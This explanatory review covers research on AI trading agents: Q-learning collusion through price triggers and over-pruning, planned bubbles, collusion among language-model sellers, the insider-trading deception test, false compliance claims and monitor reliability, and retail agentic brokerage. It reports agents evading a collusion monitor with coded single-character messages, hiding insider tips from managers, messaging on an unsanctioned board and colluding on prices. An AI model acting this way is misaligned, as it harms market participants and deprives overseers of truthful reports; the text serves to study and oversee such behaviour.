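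In each period, the agents trade a new asset that expires at the end of the period, like an option in its last hours. Its value varies randomly around an average of 1. Speculators (two in the main experiments) know the exact value before they trade. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts. Long-term investors, such as pension funds that hold the asset as a hedge, ignore news about its value, selling when the price is above average and buying when it is below. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders and sets the price, aiming to keep its own holdings small and the price close to the asset's value.

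In the main version, long-term investors sell 500 shares for every dollar the price is above the average. The market maker can therefore match an order for 500 shares by raising the price about a dollar, so each share bought adds about 0.2 cents to the price.

Suppose the asset is worth $2 this period. Both speculators want to buy, but each one's purchases raise the price for the other. The paper's formulas give these results:

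| Orders | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 167 shares (competition) | $1.67 | $55.6 each |
| Both buy 125 shares (cartel) | $1.50 | $62.5 each |
| One buys 167, the other 125 | $1.58 | $69.4 and $52.1 |

In the competitive benchmark, each speculator maximises its own profit for the period, given what the other does. In the cartel benchmark, they maximise their joint profit, so they buy less and pay less. The last row shows that either member can earn more by breaking the cartel.

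Dou and colleagues score the agents by where their profit *π* falls between the two benchmarks:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_{competitive}}{\pi_{cartel} - \pi_{competitive}}$$

With little noise, the average score was about 0.75, which overstates how close the agents came to a monopoly. In the example, the speculators reach 0.75 when each buys 146 shares, halfway between the two benchmarks, and even a perfect cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than competitors. Dou and colleagues put the agents' gain over competition at about 10%.

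### Holding back when the price is clear

Each agent chooses its order based on the asset's current value, the asset's value last period and last period's price. It has no information about who else is trading. In the low-noise market, the noise traders' typical order is a tenth of a share, which moves the price by 0.02 cents. When one speculator in the example raises its order from 125 shares to 167, the price rises by 8 cents, a change that nothing else in this market could plausibly have caused.

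Such clear prices make possible a price-trigger strategy, which the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter introduced in 1984. Traders trade cautiously as long as the price stays within a threshold. If the price moves beyond it, they trade aggressively for a time, which lowers everybody's profit. No trader has a reason to trade aggressively sooner if the expected loss from that period is larger than the gain.

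Q-learning agents can't reason this out, but they can learn the same behaviour by trial and error. Early in training they choose mostly at random, and large orders earn the most against a rival that trades at random. As the agents explore less, both place large orders, which lowers their profits and then their estimates of what large orders are worth.

Eventually small orders look better, but only when last period's price moved moderately in response to the asset's value. If both agents then place small orders, the price moves moderately again and the situation repeats. The agents keep earning good profits, and their estimates for small orders rise. After the price has moved strongly, large orders remain the better choice, so any agent that trades aggressively faces an aggressive rival in the next period.

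In one test of this account, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order from the noise traders after training. When the order was about 0.25% of an agent's usual order, the agents did not react. At 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount each time, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that. A trigger should produce this pattern, because the reaction would depend on whether the price crossed a threshold and hardly on how far.

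In another test, the researchers made one agent trade aggressively for a single period. It gained and its rival lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and both lost.

In the most convincing test, the agents could no longer observe last period's price, and their score dropped to zero. This is strong evidence that they relied on that price to sustain their arrangement. A supervisor with access to firms' programs could repeat the test in a simulator, whereas exchange records alone would show only traders placing moderate orders.

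### Holding back after bad luck

The researchers then raised the noise traders' typical order from a tenth of a share to 100 shares. Random orders now moved the price by about 20 cents, enough to hide the 8 cents that one aggressive speculator adds in the example. The agents stopped reacting to surprise orders and aggressive rivals, but they still earned about $54 each per period, the same as in the low-noise market.

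This happens because of how Q-learning corrects its mistakes. With this much noise, the profit from a single period is weak evidence of whether an order was good. Against a rival that buys 167 shares, buying 167 earns only $3.50 more on average than buying 125, but a typical random order raises or lowers the profit on 167 shares by $33.

Suppose the noise traders happen to buy heavily when an agent tries large purchases. The agent overpays, loses money and lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are. It then rarely places them, so the estimate stays too low. If the noise traders sell instead, the agent makes a large profit and its estimate becomes too high. But it then keeps placing large orders, and more typical results bring the estimate back down.

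Only the mistakes caused by bad luck last, and they affect large orders more because profits from large orders vary more. Dou and colleagues call the result over-pruning. Both agents drift towards small orders, and each benefits because the other is less aggressive. The learning investors in the fund experiment made a similar mistake when they kept withdrawing after losses, but it hurt them.

Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that in both mechanisms the agents "are not acting aggressively, and in the long run, it's good for them". The difference between the mechanisms still matters to an overseer. When the researchers made the agents put more weight on future profits, collusion increased in the low-noise market, as the theory of punishment predicts, and hardly changed in the high-noise market. Dou and colleagues also warn that limiting an agent's memory or complexity might prevent price triggers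 but make over-pruning worse.

### Who pays, and what happens to prices

In the low-noise market, the two agents' combined profit of about $108 per period came from the long-term investors. In the high-noise market, long-term investors lost about $88 and noise traders about $20. The market maker roughly broke even in both markets.

Most of these losses would have occurred without collusion. By the paper's formulas, two competing speculators would have made about $98 between them, because they know the asset's value and the others do not. Collusion added roughly $10 to that.

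It also made prices less accurate. In the example, the asset is worth $1 more than average. The price rises by 67 cents under competition, but by only 58 cents at a score of 0.75. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by the variance of the speculators' orders relative to that of the noise traders' orders. The restraint in the example reduces this measure by about 23%.

Dou and colleagues count a market as liquid if the market maker has to take on little extra inventory when noise traders' orders change. Liquidity also fell as collusion increased, whichever mechanism produced the collusion. In the 2024 version of the paper, they point out a paradox in the price-trigger case, where the agents can coordinate only if prices reveal a lot, but their coordination makes prices reveal less.

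### Planning a bubble

The agents in the first paper are reactive, meaning they learn what an order is worth from what happened after similar orders. A planning agent also has built-in structure that helps it predict how its order will change later situations, so it can choose the order as one step in a sequence. Goldstein calls this version coupled Q-learning, and it should be especially useful for schemes that cost money at first and make a profit several steps later.

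The team's second paper, which Dou (2026) describes in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, puts such agents in a different market. The market includes trend followers, who buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mistaken prices but cannot trade enough to correct them.

In an invented example of the scheme, good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102, and every 100 shares of net purchases raise the price by $1. Two agents buy 150 shares each, paying $101.50 per share on average and raising the price to $103. Trend followers notice the rise and order 300 shares. The agents sell their 300 shares at the same moment, so net purchases are zero and the shares trade at $103.

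The agents make $450 between them. When the price settles at $102, the trend followers have lost $300. The other $150 comes from whoever sold to the agents before the price reflected the news.

Dou gives two reasons why this should be harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each agent would do better to sell before the other does, so the incentive to abandon the plan is strongest just before it pays off. Punishment is also weak if no large bubble forms, presumably because the others then can't hurt the agent that defected by bringing down an inflated price.

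In the simulation, the planning agents overcame both problems by using more elaborate versions of the price triggers in the first paper. Where trend following was strong, they learned to buy together and then sell together. Goldstein gives an example in which the asset's value rises, the price climbs well above that value, and the agents' sales bring the price back down. Reactive agents behaved differently, which suggests that planning was responsible.

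The result depends heavily on how the designers chose to make the victims behave, as it did with the herding crowd in the experiment on square-root price impact. If the trend followers stopped buying after repeated losses, the agents would have nobody to sell to. An arbitrageur who could sell short at $103 would make $1 a share in the example and shrink the bubble.

An overseer might also mistake the scheme for ordinary overreaction, since the price move begins with real news. To tell the two apart, the overseer would have to see that the same few accounts repeatedly bought at prices above the asset's value and then sold together.

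### Objections to the simulations

Each training run ended only when no agent had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. If each period were one second of a stock exchange's trading day, a run would last more than three years at the low end and about 8,500 years at the high end.

The economist Hao Yang discussed the paper at a workshop, using slides also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Yang (2025) asks whether anyone trains trading programs for so long in practice, whether enough data exist to do it, and what happens when market conditions change from one episode to the next.

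Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before letting them trade, much as carmakers train self-driving cars. On their computers, an experiment of 1,000 runs took at most six hours. This answers the objection about time but not the one about changing conditions. Their agents also learned alongside each other, so each developed habits that suited the other's. Two rival firms would probably train their agents separately, in different simulators, and the resulting habits might not be compatible.

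The market itself is favourable to price triggers. They dominated only when the noise traders' typical order was below about 3 shares, while the two speculators in the example together trade 250 or more. Dou and colleagues also prove that price triggers cannot sustain collusion if the market maker cares mostly about setting an accurate price. Market makers on stock exchanges watch orders closely for information, which is a reason to expect less of this kind of collusion there.

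The paper's simulation of such a market is less informative than the proof. It cuts the long-term investors' response, *ξ*, from 500 shares per dollar to 5, and leaves the weight on accurate pricing, *θ*, at 0.1. By the paper's own formula, the market maker's estimate of the asset's value then has this weight in the price:

$$\frac{\theta}{\xi^2 + \theta} = \frac{0.1}{25.1} \approx 0.4\%$$

The market maker still gives almost no weight to the information in orders. But each random share now moves the price 100 times as far, so the experiment is closer to a repeat of the high-noise case.

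A score of 0.75 is also poor evidence of collusion by itself, because two agents that picked at random from the menu of orders would score about 0.68. The menu has 15 order sizes, from slightly below the cartel's to slightly above the competitive one, which in the example means between 121 and 171 shares.

This objection does not undermine the price-trigger result, because the agents' score fell to zero when they could not see the last price. It applies more to the over-pruning result. In the high-noise market, the agents earned about $54 per period, while random choice would earn about $53. With even more noise, they earned $54.50, close to the cartel's $55, so they do seem to have favoured small orders rather than merely failed to learn. But most of the gain over competition came from the menu.

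Other economists doubt that such results should be called collusion. Xavier Lambin's 2024 working paper on pricing algorithms, *Less than Meets the Eye*, attributes "algorithmic seeming collusion" to programs that experiment at the same time. Dou and colleagues reply that studies that find high profits without punishment largely rely on restricting what the algorithms can do, whereas over-pruning arises in more capable agents.

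They concede that over-pruning may not count as collusion under the definition in a 2020 study of pricing algorithms by Calvano and co-authors, because it comes from a learning bias. Their definition requires only that profits exceed the competitive level and that each agent could gain for a period at the others' expense. They argue that the two mechanisms do much the same damage to markets. That is a good reason to study both, but a supervisor who wants to stop the behaviour still has to know which mechanism is causing it.

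Yang is more sympathetic than his questions suggest, and cites other work in which Q-learning agents prefer safe choices, including a study by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo of market makers that do not undercut each other. Goldstein thinks regulators may need a new approach because agents can coordinate without communicating, but Yang considers it good news that the agents behave as economic theory predicts, since policies based on that theory remain largely valid. How the law should treat coordination without an agreement is a separate question.

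### Different agents and new competitors

Over-pruning helps the agents only if they all do it. In the 2023 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues wrote that the agents can collude in this way "as long as the algorithms are equally naive", and that such collusion is more likely when no speculator seeks an advantage from a better algorithm. Real trading firms spend heavily to get such an advantage. In the example, though, the reward would be small, because the best possible order against a rival that buys 146 shares earns only about 3% more than another order of 146.

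The 2025 version covers agents with different learning rates and agents that also learn which rate to use. Dou and colleagues report that collusion persists across a broad range of settings. These agents all use variations on Q-learning, so the results do not show what would happen if one firm used a quite different method.

More capable agents might collude more. When the researchers let the agents remember more past prices, values or orders, price-trigger collusion became stronger. The researchers left the study of agents with neural networks to future work.

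Outside traders are a more serious threat to collusion, because colluding agents limit their trading and leave profits for others to take. If a third trader in the example also knew that the asset was worth $2, and the two agents kept buying 146 shares each, the third trader would buy about 104 shares and earn about $22. Each agent's profit would fall by half. In the low-noise market, the third trader's purchases would also push the price past the threshold and set off aggressive trading.

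Dou and colleagues ran their market with between two and nine agents. In the low-noise version, as the number of agents rose from four, the collusion score fell and prices became more informative. The danger is therefore greatest where only a few firms have the relevant information. Adding agents in this way is still a less demanding test of collusion than having a new trader enter an existing market, because all the agents in a run learned together from the start.

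### Whether agents can tell a laboratory from a market

Experiments with people always raise the question of whether the participants would behave the same way outside the laboratory as inside it. Goldstein argues that this concern is unlikely to arise with AI agents, "as they do not know the difference between the two", and that the results are therefore quite credible for real markets. In his slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) makes the weaker claim that these experiments are "less subject to external validity concerns".

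The argument works for part of the problem. A Q-learning agent in the first paper has a table with entries for values and prices but none for whether it is in an experiment, so it cannot behave differently because researchers are studying it.

But a laboratory can also mislead because it differs from the real market, whether or not the participants notice. The first paper gives good reasons to worry about this, since more noise replaced one mechanism with another and hiding a single number eliminated the collusion. An agent moved to a real market would act on estimates it learned under the simulator's noise, prices and rivals. The weaker wording in the slides is therefore easier to defend.

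For language models, even the first part of the argument is doubtful, because their instructions may reveal that the market is artificial. When Ouyang and Sui changed the prompts of their language-model traders, the size of the bubbles changed significantly. Their markets also reproduced findings from a classic 1988 experiment with human traders, but the models' training data could have included descriptions of that experiment.

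In the false-news tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune to false reports only when they were labelled adversarial. A language-model trader that behaves well in a simulation may be responding to signs that the market is simulated. Researchers could check by running the same market twice, once with instructions that describe an experiment and once with the instructions, news feed and account data that a real broker would give the agent.

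## Language-model agents that write to rivals and to managers

The Q-learning traders could coordinate only through prices. A language-model trader can also write to its competitors, and its manager can ask it to explain what it did. Messages to rivals might help sellers keep prices high, and a false report could hide an illegal trade from the manager responsible for it.

### Five sellers with a private channel

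In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all played by language models. Each lot cost a seller $80 to supply and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, a trader could post one bid or ask for one lot. The simulator matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set the price halfway between them, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 led to a trade at $93.

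The agents were instructed to make as much profit as possible for their companies. Each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who read it before the next round. The instructions did not suggest using these messages to collude.

In the main experiments, all the traders ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. These are the average results, with the number of lots estimated by dividing total profit by the average profit per lot:

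| Setting | Trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could write to each other asked for higher prices, and their asks became more alike as the session went on. A second language model found more signs of coordination in these sellers' private reasoning. The average trade price was $2.81 higher than without messages. Judging by the published confidence intervals, this difference is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly short of the usual threshold for significance.

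The higher prices did not increase the sellers' profits. The sellers seem to have held out for more than buyers would pay, and sold only 43 of a possible 150 lots. By the same rough estimate, the buyers' total gain fell from about $980 to $410, mostly because there were fewer trades. The difference in the sellers' profits could easily be chance, because there were only ten sessions in each setting and profits without messages varied widely. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 sellers with messages made $603 when some of the buyers ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

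Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100, as the competitive price. But with five sellers and five buyers, everyone can trade at any price in that range, so competition alone does not fix the price at $90. A price of $96 could come from either hard bargaining or a cartel.

### High prices without messages

Language models can also keep prices high without writing to each other. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave two GPT-4 agents competing products to sell for 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. It was told to maximise long-run profit, but not whether its rival was a program.

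Under the paper's demand formula, competing sellers with a unit cost of $1 would charge about $1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.92 and earn roughly 50% more. The researchers tested two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One set warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and the agents that received it made profits close to a monopolist's. The other set mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales volume, and the agents that received it charged lower prices. Agents given the first set also said this when asked, so the difference came from what the instructions emphasised. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results continue to hold with GPT-5.2.

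The agents' written plans show one reason for the high prices. Most sentences that mentioned a price war were about avoiding one. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers returned completed runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. It chose a substantially higher price. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices over several periods, much as the Q-learning traders punished aggressive trading.

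The two experiments differ too much for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of messages. Fish and colleagues used only two sellers, ten times as many rounds, and buyers who followed a formula and could not bargain. The comparison within the metals market is a better guide. Sellers there who could not exchange messages stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds, so messages probably helped a larger group keep its asks high for longer. Blocking messages might weaken coordination among five sellers but would not prevent it between two.

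### Monitoring the messages

Agrawal and colleagues also added an overseer, a language model that read the sellers' messages each round and scored them for collusion from 1 to 4. The sellers' instructions included a warning that colluders would lose their trading licences. After any score of 4, the simulator limited every seller to messages of five characters for the rest of the session.

The average trade price fell to $86.24, slightly below its level without messages. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single characters, such as "~", which could mean keeping prices steady, or "↓", which could mean lowering them. Another planned to find out what its rivals thought "without signaling collusion or price fixing". A seller that knows it is monitored can therefore choose innocent-looking words. The experiment introduced the warning, the monitoring and the message limit together, so it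 does not show which of them lowered prices.

The overseer made almost no difference once the sellers were under pressure from their own company. In these sessions, the instructions included a message from the chief executive saying that management was scoring the average price of each seller's trades, and that any seller failing to maintain healthy margins would be "decommissioned". The average price rose to about $96 with or without the overseer.

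This is weak evidence of collusion, because the message rewarded a high price per trade even if the seller made few trades. Five sellers could each refuse low bids for that reason without coordinating, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. But it does show that watching messages has limits when the company creates the incentive to keep prices high. An overseer would also need to see the targets each firm sets for its agents.

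An overseer also cannot assume that agents will use only the channels their designers gave them. Outside finance, the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

A firm can also tell its agents not to collude, but recent experiments with this approach have had mixed results. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an instruction to avoid tacit collusion brought prices down almost to cost, even though it didn't explain how to avoid it. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found that a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging the agents for expected legal damages brought prices close to that level, and adding another active seller lowered them further. Both measures changed what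 the agents could earn, which made high prices less attractive even to an agent that ignored the warning.

### An insider tip and a false report

In the best-known test of what a trading agent writes to its own manager, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 play an AI investment manager under pressure to perform. The model received an insider tip, traded, and reported the trade to a fictional manager. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) says that the model used the tip and avoided disclosing it, although the instructions did not tell it to lie. Varying the instructions from permissive to strongly discouraging substantially changed how often the model made the trade. Agrawal and colleagues add that pressure made both the trade and the concealment more common.

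*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the scenario with seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The public recommendation is to hold a company's shares, but the agent learns privately that a merger is imminent. If it buys, it must report the reason for the trade. Its manager then asks directly whether it knew about the merger in advance.

The researchers compared a single agent with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a trade, and the third decided and wrote the report. They used four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure, and ran every combination 100 times. In a further experiment, they trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to insider trading.

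| Setting | Traded on the tip | Still hid it when asked | Hid it, as a share of those that traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35.4% | 31.0% | 88% |
| Team of three | 68.2% | 62.2% | 91% |
| Team after honesty training | 37% | 30% | 81% |

The last column is the third column divided by the second. Teams hid the tip in twice as many runs, mainly because they traded on it twice as often. Honesty training also worked mainly by preventing trades on the tip. When a trained team used the tip, it still hid this about four times in five, so its reports would be little more useful than an untrained team's to a manager looking for illegal trades.

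The figures for teams may reflect the division of work more than agents encouraging each other. The information agent's job was to pass on relevant public and private market signals, so an insider tip could reach the trader looking like ordinary research. Onyame and colleagues did find teams that shared a cover story, but to separate the two effects they would need to test a single agent that was also told to use private signals.

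A stronger form of training did much better. A larger model wrote its own answers, and the training moved its probabilities for each next word towards those of a smaller model already trained to be honest. In teams with ethical instructions whose firm was under threat, sustained deception fell from 80% of runs to 3%. Without this training, the ethical instructions achieved little under that much pressure. The seven models are far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026, so these rates should not be applied to those systems.

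### What the insider-trading test can show

Shkolnikov argues that a false report is poor evidence of an intention to deceive. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of cases it trades and then denies having done so, although the denial doesn't depend on the trade. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a single false answer may have had a lower probability than the true one.

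The agents hid the tip in about nine out of ten cases where they had used it, so chance is a poor explanation. They might still favour the false answer for some reason other than its benefits. To test this, Shkolnikov proposes comparing how a model treats denying a real trade, which protects the profit, and admitting to a trade that never happened, which gains nothing. If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, the advantage of misleading the manager probably influences its choice. In his experiments with two families of models, some apparently deceptive behaviour did not stem from such an advantage, but in other cases the model's preference for a false answer depended on what the recipient knew.

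His other objection is that the researchers wrote a scenario that resembles a story about insider trading. The instructions include a struggling firm, a tempting tip and a suspicious manager, and a model trained on many such stories may simply be continuing this one. An overseer would receive a false report either way. But the explanation affects how often to expect the same behaviour on a real trading desk, where most days bring no tip and the agent makes thousands of routine decisions.

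The scenario has been public since 2023, so models may also recognise this test, as they may recognise a simulated market. A model that does so might behave unusually well or role-play the guilty trader. The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing conditions, such as one agent and a team, than for predicting how often a deployed agent would lie.

### False claims of compliance

An agent's explanation of its trades can be wrong even when it has no reason to deceive. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave current models $100,000 and 30 trading decisions under rules that software could check exactly, such as a ban on selling shares bought the same day. With every order, the model had to explain its reasons and how it was following the rules. The software then accepted or rejected the order.

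It rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Astra's figure is artificially low because Astra placed no orders in about 42% of sessions, and Luo and colleagues counted each of those as having no rejections. Rejections were more common when the instructions called for an aggressive style. Asking the models to avoid detection as well as make a profit had no consistent effect.

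In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a share's price had risen 15.4%, above the 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule. The model probably produced a plausible statement of compliance without checking the order against the limit. If it had been trying to deceive, it would be unlikely to have included the 15.4% figure, which exposed the violation.

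Nandi and colleagues found a similar gap between judgement and conduct in Claude Sonnet 5.5. It refused in all 240 rounds when asked to design a spoofing schedule that would evade surveillance. Yet when its task was to make a market honestly and no control blocked its orders, it bought from itself in 10 of 30 sessions. These trades were probably accidental, but such trades can give a false impression of activity. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30 sessions. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely traded with itself, and the same reminder had no detectable benefit for it but reduced its trading by about a fifth.

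### Checking the account against the trade

A second model could check the first one's reports, but a persuasive explanation can make its judgement worse. Luo and colleagues asked four models to review 256 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's orders, half of which the software had rejected. Claude Fable's results changed with the information it received:

| Information given to Claude Fable | Bad orders approved, out of 128 |
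|---|---|
| Rules, account and order | 8 |
| The same, with the trader's explanation | 19 |
| The same, with the explanation and an instruction to check it | 2 |

It approved all the good orders in all three conditions, so the instruction to check did not make it reject orders indiscriminately. The effect was clear only for Claude Fable. The bad orders that the monitors approved all broke limits on cash, holdings or borrowing, which take some arithmetic to verify. None broke the price limit or the ban on same-day resale. The explanation may have led Claude Fable to skip the arithmetic, but the experiment does not establish that.

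Where software can check a rule exactly, its decision should be final. When Luo and colleagues told the monitors what the software had decided, one monitor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, still approved 14% of the orders the software had rejected. For questions that need judgement, the monitor could assess the order before reading the explanation.

An insider trade is harder to catch because the order itself may break no rule. The offence depends on what the agent knew, so the overseer needs a record of everything the agent read before trading. The agent's private reasoning can also help. In one of Onyame and colleagues' runs, a Llama model wrote that it needed "to formulate a deceptive response", then told its manager that the timing was fortunate. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its decision.

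The firm could address this by replaying the decision, much as Fish and colleagues did when they replaced their agents' plans. It would run the agent many times with the tip and many times without it, keeping everything else the same. If the agent bought the shares in 70 of 100 runs with the tip and 10 of 100 without it, the tip was probably the reason for the trade, whatever reason the report gave. Kurshan and colleagues propose giving independent auditors a permanent role in overseeing financial AI, and an auditor could run this test without relying on the firm's account. The firm would have to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and its inputs, since a later version might make a different decision.

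## Trading agents offered to the public in 2026

All the experiments on learning traders described so far used simulated markets or recorded prices. Private investors had found unofficial ways to let language models trade with real money before a major US broker began to offer an official one in 2026.

### What a retail agent may do

The brokerage Robinhood opened its platform to customers' AI agents on 27 May 2026. Finder, a comparison website, calls this one of the first such products from a major US broker. A customer connects a language model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets models operate other software. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives instructions for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and several other platforms. The customer puts money into a separate account, and the agent can trade only there. According to Finder, agents could trade only shares at first,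 but by July they could also trade options and cryptocurrencies.

The customer decides how much the agent may do alone. At launch, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would show customers order previews "when appropriate", but disclosed that an agent could also place orders without the customer's input on each one. The company has since added an agent to its own app. According to its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, customers review each trade before the in-app agent places it, unless they switch approvals off. At the end of October, the page also advertised an upcoming feature that would let the agent research and trade continuously.

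Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* describes such automation in more detail, but it covers employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, so the terms for customers may differ. A tester could have the agent run a task as often as every minute, and each run could place several trades. With approvals off, the trading continued until the tester paused or deleted the task. Pausing did not cancel orders the agent had already sent. Under these terms, a spoofing agent's misleading orders could stay in the order book after its owner paused it.

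### What the terms disclaim

Under Robinhood's public disclosures, customers assume all risk for their agents' orders and must monitor the agents themselves. The company says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". In its launch announcement, Robinhood promises that if a trade looks wrong, support staff can review what the customer asked for and what the agent did. These statements are compatible if staff look only when there is a problem, but a customer whose agent manipulates a market profitably has little reason to report one. The disclaimer covers the agents but not their orders, which a broker can still monitor as it would any other customer's orders.

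Robinhood's employee agreement is more explicit about manipulation. It mentions spoofing, wash trading and marking the close, which means trading at the end of the day to influence the closing price. It warns that the agent may produce such patterns on its own, and makes the tester responsible for them "regardless of whether you intended it". LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) reads the public disclosures as suggesting that customers are also responsible for their agents' legal violations, but adds that a contract does not remove the harder regulatory questions.

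### How close the product is to the experiments

Byrd's agents and the Q-learning traders changed their strategies whenever they made or lost money. A language model connected to a brokerage account does not normally learn this way, because its training ended before it placed a trade. The employee agreement also bars Anthropic, the model's provider, from training on the testers' data. The in-app agent does keep a memory of the account and past conversations, which influences what it does later. It could therefore learn from its trades, much as the language-model traders in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* learned from their own notes. This is a much weaker form of trial and error than the training in most of the experiments.

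The agent has some of the tools a manipulator would need. In June, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed tools for placing and cancelling orders, the two actions in a spoof. It also listed price quotes but no view of the full order book, and the agent could not sell short.

The agent can also read the positions in all of a customer's Robinhood accounts, although it can trade in only one. It could discover that buying a share in the small account raises the value of a larger holding elsewhere. The benchmark manipulator profited from such an outside position. Options could strengthen the incentive to move prices, because a trader can profit from a price move on many shares after spending only a small amount on options.

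The same protocol can connect a language model to other services. A customer who connected a brokerage account and a social media account would give one model control of the trades and the posts. Byrd's experiment divided these between two programs. Having these tools is not evidence that an agent uses them to manipulate the market, and most private investors trade too little to move a large company's share price. The prices of thinly traded shares and small cryptocurrencies are easier to move.

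### How much money the agents control

Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told analysts on 27 October that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. Sci-Tech Today's *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) puts total platform assets at $396 billion at the end of September, so agentic accounts held about 0.06% of the total. Tenev also said that use of the agents was accelerating, but one total is not enough to confirm this.

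Even this small fraction is more than the $160 million that 10,000 agents spent in the earlier example of a false report. The effect would be comparable only if most of the money were uninvested and the agents all bought the same share at about the same time. The total also includes agents that ask their owners to approve each trade. Waiting for approval would slow the reaction, and some owners would refuse.

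### Bots on prediction markets

AI trading may have gone further in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. In the CNA commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded before describes using an AI coding agent to build a program that trades around the clock on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. He reports that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets on Polymarket, and that 14 of its 20 most profitable accounts are bots.

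Both figures are second-hand. The commentary attributes the first to the analytics company LayerHub, using data from the news site CoinDesk, and does not explain how anybody distinguished AI agents from people or simpler programs. A wallet is also a poor unit of measurement, because one person can open many and some wallets trade far more than others. Suppose bots own 30 of 100 wallets and people own the rest. Bots would do about 4% of the trading if each bot wallet traded a tenth as much as a person's, and about 96% if each traded 50 times as much.

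The figure for profitable accounts has a different weakness, because a bot is not necessarily a trading agent. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 48 cents, and one that pays $1 when it doesn't costs 49 cents, a program following a fixed rule can find the pair, buy both for 97 cents and make 3 cents whatever happens. The commentary also estimates that algorithms account for 70% to 80% of spot currency trading, but that figure includes programs that follow fixed rules, so it does not measure the use of agents that choose their own strategies.

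The hydrologist's own program is better evidence of how little it now takes to build a trading agent. It reads news, Reddit and Twitter, estimates the probability of an event, and sets the size of its bet by the Kelly criterion. For a contract that costs *p* and pays 1, the standard formula gives the fraction of the trader's money to bet as

$$f = \frac{q - p}{1 - p}$$

where *q* is the trader's estimate of the probability. With a contract at 40 cents and an estimate of 45%, the formula recommends betting about 8% of the money. If a false post raises the estimate to 70%, the recommended bet rises to 50%. The formula assumes that the estimate is right, so a program that applies it without a limit turns a false report directly into a large position.

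### Slower adoption by institutions

Professional firms appear more cautious. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, although this could change quickly. Her evidence is a Financial Markets Standards Board review that offers a practitioners' view. According to the CNA commentary, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had concluded in April that the financial system was not yet using generative or agentic AI in a way that created systemic risk.

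Two articles in the trade publication Risk.net expressed similar caution later in the year. In October, *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advised scepticism about claims of adoption because firms have no clear definition of an AI agent and no way to measure the return on one. In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders know the work well, but they have an interest in believing that a machine cannot do it.

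Because agentic AI lacks a definition, estimates of its adoption can be too low as well as too high. Dou and colleagues say that firms already train learning programs in simulated markets before letting them trade. A firm may class such a program as an ordinary algorithm and leave it out when asked about agentic AI, even though the program is more like the traders in the experiments than a chatbot with a brokerage account is.

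The hydrologist makes a related criticism of the Bank's committee, which he thinks is watching regulated firms while thousands of private individuals build their own agents. The committee could not tell from slow adoption by banks how quickly these people are adding agents to the market. He also claims that nearly all such agents run on the same few models, which is plausible, but he gives no data.

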